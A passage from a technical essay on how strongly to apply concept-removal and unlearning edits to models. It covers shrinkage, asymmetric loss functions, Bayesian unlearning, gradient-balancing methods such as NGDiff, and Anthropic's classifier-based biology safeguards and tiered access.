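| Best equal fraction | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| GEDIT's 56 percent | 0.56 | 0.56 | 2.59 |

Under this prior, applying every edit at 56 percent strength is worse than applying it at full strength. The rule's success in Liu and colleagues' long runs of edits therefore probably comes from less interference between edits, which is unrelated to sampling noise.

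### Noise is a different problem from overlap

The main objection to this procedure is that it corrects only sampling noise. As examples accumulate, σ² falls toward zero and μ falls with it, so with unlimited examples the formula prescribes a full-strength edit for every concept. But a full-strength edit can still ruin neighboring concepts, because their overlap with the target is a property of the model and doesn't shrink with more examples. Even if the direction for "horse" is estimated exactly, it may overlap with "donkey", so an engineer who weakens the edit to protect "donkey" is not correcting a measurement error.

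A simple case shows how the two reasons combine. Let A = τ²q be the variance of the ideal change, and suppose the neighbors shouldn't change at all. They move ρ times as far as the target, where ρ is the spillover ratio, and their squared movement has a weight of w in the loss. If the edit makes a fraction s of the intended change, the expected loss per coordinate is

(1 − s)²A + s²σ² + wρ²s²(A + σ²)

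The first two terms are the error at the target, and the third is the damage to neighbors. The best fraction is

s = A/(A + σ²) × 1/(1 + wρ²)

The first factor is shrinkage, and the second is a correction for overlap. Take ρ = 0.5 and w = 4, which makes the overlap factor 0.5, and let σ² be 1 when ten examples define the edit:

| Examples | Shrinkage only, q = 2 | With overlap, q = 2 | Shrinkage only, q = 18 | With overlap, q = 18 |
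|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

We can estimate σ² and τ² from past edits, but not w, which is a judgment about how much damage to neighbors matters. The second factor, like μ, weakens the change at both the target and the neighbors.

Sampling noise and overlap with the old keys can lead to the same edit strength, so we can't tell from μ alone which is the reason for weakening edits. The average of ρ² over the old keys is 1/q, so an engineer with no sampling noise who gives the average disturbance a weight of μ would also choose the fraction q/(μ + q). An experiment could separate the two explanations by defining the same edits with 5, 50 and 500 examples and finding the best μ each time. The best μ should fall roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples if noise is the reason, and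 level off if overlap is.

Research on averaging models supports the objection. In *Optimal Model Averaging*, Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021) consider someone who has estimated a mean from a few samples and can mix in a second estimate. The best weight on the second estimate is e₀/(e₀ + e₁), where e₀ and e₁ are the expected squared errors of the first and second estimates. When the second estimate is a constant, this is shrinkage, and they relate it to the James–Stein estimator. Averaging an edited model's weights with the original model's is also shrinkage, because it scales the edit down.

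As samples accumulate, e₀ and the best weight on the constant both go to zero. If the squared distance between the true mean and the constant is a quarter of the variance of one sample, the best weight is 0.17 with 20 samples and 0.04 with 100. An equal mix after 100 samples would have 6.5 times the expected squared error of the unmixed estimate. By the same calculation, halving an edit whose direction is well measured moves it much further from the ideal change, so only the harm to neighbors could justify halving it.

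Grimberg and colleagues point out that e₁ depends on the unknown true mean, so we can't apply their formula directly to a single problem. Pooling many edits helps because it lets us estimate how large ideal changes usually are.

### Intended changes that aren't measurements

The construction also requires r to be a measurement of one true value. For a steering vector or the class averages in LEACE, r is an average over examples, and resampling shows how far it might be from the average over unlimited examples. In MEMIT, an optimizer searches for a vector v that makes the model produce the new fact, and many different vectors may do this equally well. Repeating the search from other starting points or with other phrasings would produce a range of vectors, but they would not be scattered around one true value, and the average of two vectors that work may not work.

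The spread can also be misleadingly small if the search overshoots in the same way every time, because the repeated answers will agree closely but all be wrong. Gradient-based unlearning has no separate r to resample, since the change emerges during training. An engineer could retrain on resampled forget sets and compare the results, but the variation would mix sampling noise with the effects of the learning rate and the stopping point.

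Even a good estimate of the ideal change in weights may predict behavior poorly. *DisTaC* reports that fine-tuned models kept comparable or better accuracy when their task vectors were scaled down by a broad range of factors. If a task vector can have its full effect at partial strength, squared distance from the ideal vector is a poor measure of success.

### The concept that matters most may be the outlier

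Suppose 99 routine edits correct outdated facts and one removes knowledge of pathogen design, which requires a much larger change. A value of τ² estimated mostly from the routine edits would make the pathogen edit too weak, just as a single outlying mean among 100 is shrunk too much in Stein's problem.

Efron and Morris's limit on how far any estimate moves would cap the harm. Another remedy is a prior that allows for occasional very large changes. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) discusses the horseshoe prior, which shrinks measurements near zero almost completely and large ones hardly at all. If the edits are shrunk toward a common average instead of zero, the outlier can also distort that average for all the other edits. *Adaptive and Robust Multi-Task Learning* (2022) addresses this by shrinking toward a Huber estimate, a type of average that limits the influence of extreme values.

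These remedies help only if the important concept requires an unusually large change. If the ideal change for a dangerous concept is of ordinary size, it would be shrunk by the usual amount, because the calculation doesn't include the harm of leaving the concept in the model.

### Attenuation by posterior probability

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that uses a posterior probability to decide how much to remove. The probability is for the concept behind an activation, not for the ideal edit. The method works with sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once. Many of these features still respond to several concepts.

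Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP) uses labeled texts to estimate how a feature's values are distributed for each concept. For a value x, APP divides the target concept's density at x by the sum of all the concepts' densities at x. The result, π, is the probability that the target concept produced x, assuming that all concepts are equally common. If x is within 2.5 standard deviations of the target's mean, APP multiplies it by 1 − π, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. For example, if there are two concepts and the target's density is three times the other's, π is 0.75, so a quarter of the value remains.

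APP therefore weakens an edit when the target shares feature values with other concepts. If the ideal edit sets a feature to zero whenever the target produced it and leaves it alone otherwise, then (1 − π)x is the average of the ideal values and minimizes the expected squared error. More labeled texts would make π more accurate, but wouldn't push it to 1 at values that several concepts share.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested APP on five datasets with Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, applying it to the model's own neurons and to four sparse autoencoders. In all 25 combinations, APP increased perplexity, a measure of prediction error, less than any of the four alternatives. The table gives results for news topics and emotions with one of the larger autoencoders. Selectivity is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the other concepts, in percentage points.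 AURA weakens each feature by a fixed factor that depends on how well the feature identifies the target.

| Method | News: selectivity | News: perplexity increase | Emotions: selectivity | Emotions: perplexity increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 60.1 | 0.23 | 23.1 | 0.08 |
| AURA | 57.7 | 0.59 | 33.6 | 0.29 |
| Setting features to zero | 60.2 | 4.76 | 12.0 | 5.46 |

For news topics, APP matched complete removal with a small fraction of the increase in perplexity. For emotions, AURA was more selective, so the method that disturbs the model least doesn't always remove a concept best. With the model's own neurons, where concepts overlap more, APP's selectivity on news topics was only 34.7 points. Across all the tests, the partial methods were more selective where the concepts' distributions were further apart (correlation 0.77).

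Two choices in APP still affect the strength. The cutoff leaves very large activations untouched, even when the target is by far the most likely cause. The assumption that concepts are equally common can matter more. If the target accounted for only 1 percent of cases in the example with two concepts, π would be 3 percent instead of 75 percent. Assuming equal priors therefore removes a rare concept much more aggressively than the squared-error argument supports. The owner of a model with hazardous knowledge might want this, but the prior would then represent how harmful a leak would be, not how common the concept is.

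### Dividing out the forgotten data

Another Bayesian approach starts from the training data. If D is the full training data, D_e the part to erase and D_r the rest, then the probability of the model's weights θ without the erased data is

p(θ | D_r) ∝ p(θ | D)/p(D_e | θ)

as long as the two parts are independent given θ. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2020), in *Variational Bayesian Unlearning*, build a training objective from this formula. In principle it leaves no strength to choose, because dividing by the likelihood of the erased data gives the same distribution as retraining. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) sets the same goal for the probabilities of a language model's answers.

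In practice, engineers have only an approximation of p(θ | D), so they again need a strength setting. The approximation is least reliable for weights to which it assigns low density. Nguyen and colleagues therefore divide out the likelihood only where the approximate density is above λ times its maximum. Raising λ from 0 to 1 shrinks the region where they unlearn from all weight values to none.

Rawat, Requeima and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges and Pitfalls of Bayesian Unlearning*, tried two versions of this approach on a network with 50 hidden units, deleting 200 of its 300 training points, and found both highly sensitive to their strength settings. The division can also fail to produce a probability distribution. Dividing one normal density by another subtracts their precisions (the reciprocals of the variances), so an approximate posterior with precision 3 divided by an erased-data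 likelihood with precision 4 would have precision −1, which is impossible for a normal distribution. They also warn that fitting the prior by empirical Bayes can make unlearning harder. One likely reason is that a prior fitted to all the data still contains information about the erased part after the division.

A Bayesian derivation can also justify the form of a loss without setting the multipliers on its terms. *Partially Blinded Unlearning* (Panda, Sourav and Prathosh, 2024) derives a loss for removing a class from an image classifier. One term makes the class's data less likely and two others keep the model's weights near their original values, but the user still chooses the multipliers on all three.

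For *Gibbs algorithms*, theory does determine the strength. These algorithms pick a model at random, with probability proportional to a reference distribution times exp(−L/λ₀), where L is the average training loss. In *Machine Unlearning for Gibbs Supervised Learning Algorithms*, Bermudez, Perlaza and Esnaola (2026) start from a model distribution trained on n₀ examples and unlearn n₁ of them by maximizing their loss, with a penalty for moving away from the original distribution. Setting the penalty coefficient λ₁ to −(n₀/n₁)λ₀ gives exactly the distribution that retraining on the remaining examples would give, provided each of those examples keeps its original weight.

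Other values of λ₁ leave the forgotten data with a weight of λ₀/λ₁ + n₁/n₀ in the training loss. Suppose n₀ = 1,000, n₁ = 100 and λ₀ = 0.01. The original weight is 0.1, and λ₁ = −0.1 reduces it to zero. Setting λ₁ to −0.2 leaves half the original weight, while −0.05 makes the weight −0.1, so training favors models that do badly on the forgotten examples.

Bermudez and colleagues' result is exact, but it requires drawing models from a known Gibbs distribution, which nobody can do for a large language model. It also uses a model retrained on only the retained data as the standard. If the concept can still be learned from those data, it survives, and anything about a neighboring concept that could be learned only from the forgotten data is lost.

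Sampling error matters again when a classifier has to learn the correction. *Temper-Then-Tilt* (Block, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the model's probability for each output by a classifier's estimate of the probability that the output belongs to the retained data. A perfect classifier would give exactly the retained distribution. With an imperfect one, the model can still output an answer it has memorized with high confidence, so the method first flattens the model's probabilities by raising them to the power 1/T, with T at least 1.

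Suppose the model gives a forbidden answer a probability of 96 percent and four alternatives 1 percent each, and the classifier's estimates are 0.01 for the forbidden answer and 0.9 for each alternative. Without flattening, the forbidden answer keeps a probability of 21 percent. Flattening the model's probabilities at T = 2 lowers this to about 3 percent. Estimation error is a reason to suppress more strongly here, the opposite of its role in shrinkage, because Block and colleagues measure leakage separately from accuracy on retained material.

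The same T also applies to answers the model should keep. Suppose the model gives one of these correct answers a probability of 96 percent and four wrong answers 1 percent each. If the classifier scores all five equally, T = 2 lowers the correct answer's probability to 71 percent. Block and colleagues prove that their bound on this added error gets worse as the entropy of the retained distribution falls, so flattening can do the most harm where the model is rightly confident.

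## When leaving too much and removing too much cost different amounts

Squared error penalizes an edit that is too weak as much as one that is too strong by the same amount. But for knowledge of pathogen design, many people would rather damage some ordinary biology knowledge than leave the dangerous part usable. The simplest way to express this preference is to put more weight on removal than on preservation. A bigger change is to reshape the loss so that it penalizes errors in opposite directions differently. The two approaches can lead to very different edits when the engineer is uncertain about the right strength.

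### Weighting the two goals

Give removal a weight of a and preservation a weight of b. For a realized fraction s and a spillover ratio ρ, the loss is

a(1 − s)² + bρ²s²

and it is lowest at

s = a/(a + bρ²)

This is the earlier correction for overlap, with w = b/a. With ρ = 0.5 and equal weights, the best fraction is 0.8. Weighting removal ten times as heavily raises it to about 0.98. The table also includes a neighbor that moves twice as far as the target. "Neighbor moves" is the neighbor's change as a share of the intended change at the target.

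| a/b | Best s, ρ = 0.5 | Neighbor moves | Best s, ρ = 2 | Neighbor moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 1.43 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.92 |

Two people would choose fairly similar edits when spillover is modest, even if one weights removal and preservation equally and the other gives removal a hundred times the weight. With large spillover, their edits would differ in strength almost fivefold.

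Even when the two goals have unequal weights, the loss is symmetric around the best fraction s*, because we can rewrite it as (a + bρ²)(s − s*)² plus a constant. An edit that overshoots s* by 0.1 adds exactly as much loss as one that undershoots by 0.1. So an engineer who can't control the realized fraction precisely has no reason to aim above or below s*, as long as the errors average zero. Uncertainty about ρ does call for a weaker edit, because the formula for s* then uses the average of ρ². If ρ averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the average of ρ² doubles from 0.25 to 0.5, and the best fraction under equal weights falls from 0.8 to 0.67.

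The weight in a training loss is also a poor guide to anyone's costs. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026), the weight on the retain loss adjusts itself during training. In the runs that removed toxic language, it ended at 43 for Llama, 78 for Mistral, 5.7 for Qwen and 0.41 for Olmo, all models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each edit had the same purpose, so the 190-fold range can't reflect different costs for toxicity or lost knowledge. It probably reflects differences in the scale of the two losses.

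Atil and colleagues summarize each result by multiplying a score for removal by a score for retained knowledge. A model with 0.9 on removal and 0.4 on retention gets 0.36, as does a model with 0.4 on removal and 0.9 on retention. On hazardous knowledge, the unedited Llama scored 0.29 and their own edit of it scored 0.00, because the edited model's general knowledge fell to about the level of guessing. That ranking is right for most products, but someone concerned only about a catastrophe would reverse it.

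### Two losses that depend on direction

Let m be the ideal strength, the one an engineer would choose with full information, and let d be the strength the engineer actually chooses. The error m − d is positive when the edit is too weak.

The *check loss* is proportional to the size of the error, with a separate rate for each direction. Suppose the loss is 9 for each unit too weak and 1 for each unit too strong. Raising d slightly reduces the loss by 9 per unit if m is above d and increases it by 1 per unit if m is below d. These balance when the probability that m lies below d is 9/(9 + 1), so the best choice is the 90th percentile of the posterior. In general, the best choice is the quantile equal to the rate for being too weak divided by the sum of the two rates. *Efficient Empirical Bayes prediction under check loss using Asymptotic Risk Estimates* (Mukherjee, Brown and Rusmevichientong,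 2015) gives the example of a shop deciding how much to stock. A lost sale usually costs more than an unsold item, so the shop should stock more than it expects to sell.

The *LINEX loss* is nearly linear on one side and exponential on the other. Hal Varian introduced it in 1975 for the assessment of real estate, and Zellner (1986), in *Biased Predictors, Rationality and the Evaluation of Forecasts*, applied it to economic forecasts. Written so that under-removal is the expensive direction, it is

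exp(η(m − d)) − η(m − d) − 1

with η > 0. (Most papers call the asymmetry parameter a, and Zellner's sign convention is the opposite.) At η = 4 the costs are:

| Size of error | Cost if too weak | Cost if too strong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 49.6 | 3.0 | 16 |
| 2 | 2,972 | 7.0 | 425 |

LINEX loss is close to squared error when errors are small. As errors grow, the ratio between the losses for equal errors in opposite directions increases without limit, so LINEX suits a harm that escalates.

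To find the best d, set the derivative of the expected loss to zero, which gives exp(ηd) = E[exp(ηm)]. If the posterior is normal with mean M and variance v, the right side equals exp(ηM + η²v/2), so

d = M + ηv/2

Under LINEX loss with a normal posterior, the best strength is the posterior mean plus half the asymmetry parameter times the posterior variance. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997) derive both this rule and the quantile rule in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*. They note that the quantile rule, unlike this one, works for a posterior of any shape. If the posterior's tails are heavy enough, the expected LINEX loss is infinite at every strength, so the engineer would need a different loss.

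Under squared error, Stein's method improves on the raw measurements only when there are at least three means to estimate. Under LINEX, one mean is enough, as Zellner points out, and the improvement comes from shifting the estimate instead of shrinking it. With a noise variance of 1 and η = 1, the risk is 0.65 for the raw measurement and 0.50 for the shifted one, whatever the true value is.

### One measurement, three answers

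Suppose the engineer measures the ideal strength as 2, in some unit such as a steering coefficient. The noise variance is 1, and the prior is normal with mean zero and variance 1. The posterior then has mean 1 and variance 0.5.

Under squared error, the engineer should use a strength of 1, half the measured value of 2. LINEX loss with η = 4 adds 4 × 0.5/2 = 1, which raises the strength to 2 and cancels the shrinkage. The check loss with costs of 9 to 1 gives 1 + 1.28 × 0.71, or about 1.9. A cost ratio of about 12 to 1 would also give 2.

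The prior affects the LINEX answer even when that answer equals the raw measurement. Without the prior, the posterior would have a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, and the same loss would give a strength of 4 instead of 2.

If the engineer tests more examples and the measurement stays at 2, the answers change as follows:

| Noise variance | Squared error | LINEX, η = 4 | Check loss, 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
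| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2.11 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With this prior, uncertainty always weakens the edit under squared error. Under the check loss, uncertainty can make the edit stronger than the measured value, because the engineer adds a margin against removing too little. LINEX gives a constant 2 only because the shrinkage and the margin cancel at this measurement. If the measurement were 1, the LINEX answer would start at 1.5 and fall to 1 as the noise disappeared.

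So uncertainty about how strong the edit should be can be a reason to make it either weaker or stronger, depending on the loss function.

The choice of loss matters less as uncertainty falls. *Invariant Measures as Estimators* (2026) proves that, for a class of smooth losses, changing the loss alters only the second-order term of the decision, and gives LINEX and squared error as an example. The check loss has a kink at zero, so it isn't smooth, and its margin shrinks more slowly. Cutting the posterior variance by a factor of 100 cuts the LINEX margin by the same factor, but the check-loss margin only by a factor of 10.

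The margin must also vary between edits. Christoffersen and Diebold show that a constant correction based on the average level of uncertainty can be worse than no correction when uncertainty is low. Suppose a team uses η = 4 and its posterior variances average 0.5, so it adds 1 to the strength of every edit. For a concept with a variance of only 0.05, the right margin is 0.1. The expected loss is 0.40 with that margin, 0.49 with no margin and 3.03 with the team's margin of 1. A team that followed a rule such as "for safety, always go one step stronger" would make this mistake on every well-measured concept.

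With a strongly asymmetric loss, a rule for concept removal can edit a model noticeably even when neither the data nor the prior gives a reason to. *A bayesian wavelet shrinkage rule under LINEX loss function* (Sousa, 2023) describes such a rule for removing noise from signals. It combines LINEX loss with a prior that gives a 90 percent chance that a coefficient is exactly zero. At an asymmetry of 4, a measurement of zero led to an estimate 0.768 away from zero, in the direction where the loss penalizes errors less. Sousa concluded that the rule no longer counts as shrinkage at that setting, and limited the simulations to weaker asymmetries.

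Empirical Bayes can also handle unequal costs. Mukherjee and colleagues use the estimated prior to find the appropriate quantile for each problem, and their formula includes future variation as well as measurement error. If the strength each prompt requires varies around the concept's ideal strength with variance 1, the total variance is 1.5 and the check-loss answer rises from 1.9 to 2.6.

The theory is weaker here than for squared error. SURE, the unbiased risk estimate, no longer applies directly, so Mukherjee and colleagues built an approximate estimate that becomes accurate when there are many problems. Their proof also requires the measurement noise to be less than about 9 percent of the future variance, which takes roughly 11 measurements per problem if each is as noisy as the future cases. The proof doesn't cover a concept that needs the same strength for every prompt.

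### Why safety edits might favor removal

An attacker can try more than once. After the edits to remove horses, prompts that only hinted at a horse still produced one 33.5 percent of the time with ESD and 7.5 percent with STEREO. If attempts succeed independently, someone who tries ten such prompts has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one horse with ESD and a 54 percent chance with STEREO. After a hundred tries, both chances are above 99.9 percent. An unwanted horse does little harm, but a single complete answer about a weapon might be all that an attacker needs. A large fall in the average leakage rate can therefore leave the chance of a serious incident almost unchanged unless the removal is very thorough.

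The harm may also have a threshold. Suppose hazardous knowledge remains fully usable until an edit makes 60 percent of the intended change, and becomes useless at that point. Let usable knowledge cost 10 and damage to neighbors cost ρ²s², where s is the edit's strength and ρ = 0.5. No edit costs 10, an edit at half strength costs 10.06, and an edit at 60 percent costs 0.09. The half-strength edit is the worst of the three because it damages neighbors and leaves the hazardous knowledge fully usable.

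Nobody will know the threshold exactly. If it is normally distributed around 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best fraction to remove is about 0.90. Halving the standard deviation lowers the best fraction to about 0.76. Measuring the threshold more precisely would therefore reduce the damage to neighboring concepts.

Developers can also correct over-removal more easily, because users complain when a model refuses harmless requests, while people who obtain dangerous help have good reason to keep quiet. The AI company Anthropic chose to block too much rather than too little with Claude Fable 5, although it used classifiers, separate AI systems that screen requests, instead of editing the model's weights. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch and sent them to a less capable model. It expected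 many false positives but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic.

Users complained, as expected. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions stopped mid-task and that the over-blocking became a running joke. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it. In the company's tests, this cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent.

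Anthropic says the original blocking included a safety margin of requests that were very likely benign. It attributed the smaller margin to a classifier that better distinguishes harmless from dangerous requests, not to a lower estimate of the harm from misuse. This fits an asymmetric loss, under which a margin should shrink when uncertainty falls and the relative weight of the two errors stays fixed. But the announcement doesn't give the rate at which the new classifier misses dangerous requests, so outsiders can't check how much protection the change removed, if any.

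### Why a fixed tilt can do harm

Removing too much also harms people, because some medical research depends on knowledge of pathogens and toxins. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. After the August update, Fable 5 still routed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet use it for their work. A loss function that leaves out the patients harmed by late treatments is wrong, even though those patients are hard to identify.

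Even when each misuse is extremely harmful, stronger removal can do more harm than good if it spoils enough legitimate answers. Suppose one successful misuse does as much harm as a million spoiled answers to legitimate questions. If stronger removal spoils ten million legitimate answers for each misuse it prevents, it does ten times as much harm as good.

The number of incidents prevented also depends on the other safeguards. With a weight of 10 on removal, a weight of 1 on preservation and ρ = 0.5, the best fraction is 0.98. If a classifier already stops 99 percent of the misuse, the weight on removal falls to 0.1 and the best fraction falls to 0.29. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A skilled attacker who can evade the classifier may also be better than most at evading the edit, which would make the edit worth even less. But if someone steals the model's parameters or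 the developer publishes them, attackers can run the model without the classifier, leaving only the edit to prevent misuse.

Attackers' ability to try repeatedly may also be a reason against a stronger edit. If the strongest available edit still leaks once in a hundred prompts, an attacker with several hundred tries will probably succeed anyway, and the edit will have damaged neighboring concepts for almost no benefit. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2025) also warn in *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* that large changes to a language model's weights may weaken its safety training and make unsafe output more likely.

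People who compare the two kinds of error will also tend to undercount over-removal. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) call unlearning an "asymmetric generalization problem", referring to testing rather than costs. A removal test has to cover many ways of asking about the same few facts, while a preservation test has to sample from every other fact the model knows, which nobody can list. An engineer who already gives removal extra weight would then unknowingly add a second bias toward it.

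Deciding how much worse one error is than the other is a moral and political judgment, and setting it through a parameter can hide that. Few people who read "η = 4" in a configuration file would realize that it penalizes an edit that is 2 units too weak 425 times as heavily as one that is 2 units too strong. If someone rescaled the strength so that the old 2 became 20, the same η would make this imbalance vastly more extreme. Even in house-price prediction, where the stakes are easier to state in money, *Incorporating Asymmetric Loss for Real Estate Prediction with Area-level Spatial Data* (2024) describes the choice of this parameter as unsettled.

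Anyone with a team's records could infer the judgment behind its edits. Zellner shows how to estimate the asymmetry parameter, η, from the average bias of past forecasts and their variance. If a team's edits are on average 1 unit stronger than its own posterior means, and the variance averages 0.5, the implied η is 2 × 1/0.5 = 4. As he acknowledges, a systematic bias could also be a mistake, so the estimate would be a reason to question the team but wouldn't prove what it intended.

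The disagreement about safety edits is mostly about how much a stronger edit would reduce the probability of serious misuse with everything else unchanged. A substantial reduction would justify a lot of damage to neighboring concepts because the possible catastrophe is so large, but a reduction close to zero would justify very little, even if the catastrophe would be far worse than the damage. None of the unlearning benchmarks discussed so far measures this reduction, because they test models without their other safeguards and without attackers who have real goals. Until someone measures it, a stronger edit for hazardous knowledge seems reasonable mainly where other safeguards are absent or likely to fail.

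### Privacy, copyright and factual correction

When a person or publisher asks a developer to remove their data, the goal is usually to match a model retrained without that data. Removing too much misses that goal as well as damaging related knowledge. It can also reduce privacy, because unusually high error on a text can reveal that it was deleted.

Liu, Lou and colleagues give the training process a target to stop at. They give a second language model a few examples of a retrained model's answers and use it to predict the retrained model's answers to the rest of the forget set. Training then penalizes the original model for moving away from those predictions. With NPO and a retain loss, their full method raised TOFU's score for similarity to the retrained model from 0.09 to 0.79 when forgetting 5 percent of the fictional authors.

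The method also acts most strongly on the forgotten examples that most resemble retained material, on the grounds that the model has memorized these more deeply. The weighted formula above would weaken the edit for these examples because spillover is larger. Both approaches can be reasonable, since matching a retrained model is a different goal from leaving similar retained material unchanged.

For copyright, the cost of under-removal probably grows roughly in proportion to the number of protected passages the model reproduces, so a check loss with a moderate ratio would suit this case. An exponential penalty would be hard to justify unless a single leaked passage could have severe legal consequences.

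When an edit corrects a fact, leaving too much and removing too much are closer to equally harmful. After an edit to Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue, a wrong answer about Darrieux and a wrong answer about Léon Blum are the same kind of error. The main difference is how often people ask each question, and weighting the errors by that frequency can account for it. Some facts are exceptions, such as a corrected drug dose, where leaving the old answer in place could kill someone.

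The purpose may call for a different kind of edit as well as a different strength. When Atil and colleagues applied their loss for hazardous knowledge to toxic language, toxicity fell by 2 to 3 percent, compared with 6 to 24 percent for a loss designed for toxic language.

### Different strengths for different users

Part of the conflict comes from using one setting for everyone. Suppose half of all requests come from the public, with a weight of 10 on removal, and half from vetted researchers, with a weight of 0.1. With a preservation weight of 1 and ρ = 0.5, the best fraction to remove is 0.98 for the public and 0.29 for the researchers. The best single setting would be 0.95, and its total loss would be about 50 percent higher than with separate settings. Almost all of the extra loss would fall on the researchers.

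Anthropic now separates its users in this way. In October it introduced three levels of access for vetted security professionals, while its generally available models block most cybersecurity work (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). In November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

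A company can easily switch classifiers on or off for each customer, and it could vary a steering coefficient in the same way. Weight edits are harder to vary, because each level of access would need its own copy of the model. Giving customers different levels of access doesn't work for a model with published weights, because anyone can download the least restricted version.

Vetting is also imperfect. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*, 2026). Scientific credentials alone therefore don't justify unrestricted access, and the weight on removal should be lower for vetted users than for the public, but still above zero.

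## How training methods give one goal priority

Most unlearning methods can account for the relative harm of under-removal and over-removal only through λ, the weight on the retain loss. If training settles at a minimum of the weighted sum of the two losses, a small further reduction in the retain loss would raise the forget loss by λ times as much. Several recent methods adjust λ automatically during training, but they differ in which goal they prioritize when forgetting and retention conflict.

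### Why one fixed weight is hard to choose

Jin, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning as multi-task optimization*, tested *gradient difference*, the weighted sum with a sign-reversed forget loss. They trained five language models on TOFU's invented authors and then had each model forget 10 percent of them. The table shows how closely each model's text matched the original answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, first for forgotten authors and then for retained ones. Before the edits, every score was about 1. The last column shows their own method, NGDiff.

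| Model | λ = 9 | λ = 1 | λ = 1/9 | NGDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.03 / 0.31 | 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 0.75 |
| Falcon-1B | 0.04 / 0.43 | 0.00 / 0.31 | 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 0.43 |
| GPT2-XL | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.25 | 0 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.01 / 0.32 | 0 / 0 | 0.00 / 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.01 / 1.00 |

At λ = 9, the method removed nothing from Mistral, but it removed almost all of the target from GPT2-XL, along with most of what that model should have kept. Tuning λ on one model would therefore have helped little in choosing it for the other.

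The balance also shifts within a single run. *BLUR* (Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked NPO with λ = 1 for about 1,000 steps on MUSE's news articles. The gradients of the forget and retain losses mostly pointed in opposing directions, and the combined update kept switching between favoring one loss and favoring the other. Other values of λ between 0.5 and 2 gave the same pattern. A fixed λ should produce this switching, since the update follows whichever loss offers the larger gain at that moment, though *BLUR* treats it as a defect. The switching does show that a fixed λ can't guarantee priority to either goal.

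### Giving both gradients the same length

NGDiff, short for normalized gradient difference, recomputes the balance at every step. Let g_R and g_F be the gradients of ordinary prediction error on the retain and forget sets. The update is

θ ← θ − η · (g_R/‖g_R‖ − g_F/‖g_F‖)

where η is the learning rate. This is gradient difference with λ = ‖g_F‖/‖g_R‖, apart from the overall step size. If φ is the angle between the gradients, a small step lowers the retain error by about η‖g_R‖(1 − cos φ) and raises the forget error by about η‖g_F‖(1 − cos φ). Both goals gain unless the gradients point in exactly the same direction.

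The learning rate has its own rule. Write g for the combined direction in the parentheses and H_R for the matrix of second derivatives of the retain error. NGDiff uses

η = g_Rᵀg / (gᵀH_R g)

which minimizes a quadratic approximation of the retain error along g. It estimates the two quantities from the retain error at three points. Suppose the error is 1.00 now, 0.97 after a trial step forward and 1.05 after an equal step backward. The fitted curve reaches its minimum at twice the trial step, so the learning rate doubles. Repeating this every ten steps adds less than 7 percent to the computation.

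This rule leaves out the forget error because that error has no maximum, so maximizing it would require an infinite step. The two goals count equally in the direction of the update, but only retention determines its size. For Phi-1.5, the automatic rate raised the score on retained authors from 0.61 to 0.75.

Jin and colleagues also prove that the final model is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other model does better on one error without doing worse on the other. The theorem requires the weights on the two losses to converge, and its proof assumes that training stops at a global minimum of the weighted sum. They acknowledge that training may not reach one. With the unbounded sign-reversed loss, there is usually no minimum to reach. Pareto optimality is also a weak recommendation because, as they point out, a model that remembers everything perfectly can be Pareto optimal too.

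In their tests, NGDiff was much more consistent than any fixed weight, but it did not always succeed. On MUSE's news articles, Llama-2-7B kept 86 percent of its score on retained material, while its verbatim recall of the forgotten articles fell from 0.56 to 0.04. But Phi-1.5's score on retained material fell from 0.372 to 0.001, and Falcon-1B's fell from 0.386 to 0.025. These small models had learned the articles poorly, so there was little to remove and the edit mostly did damage.

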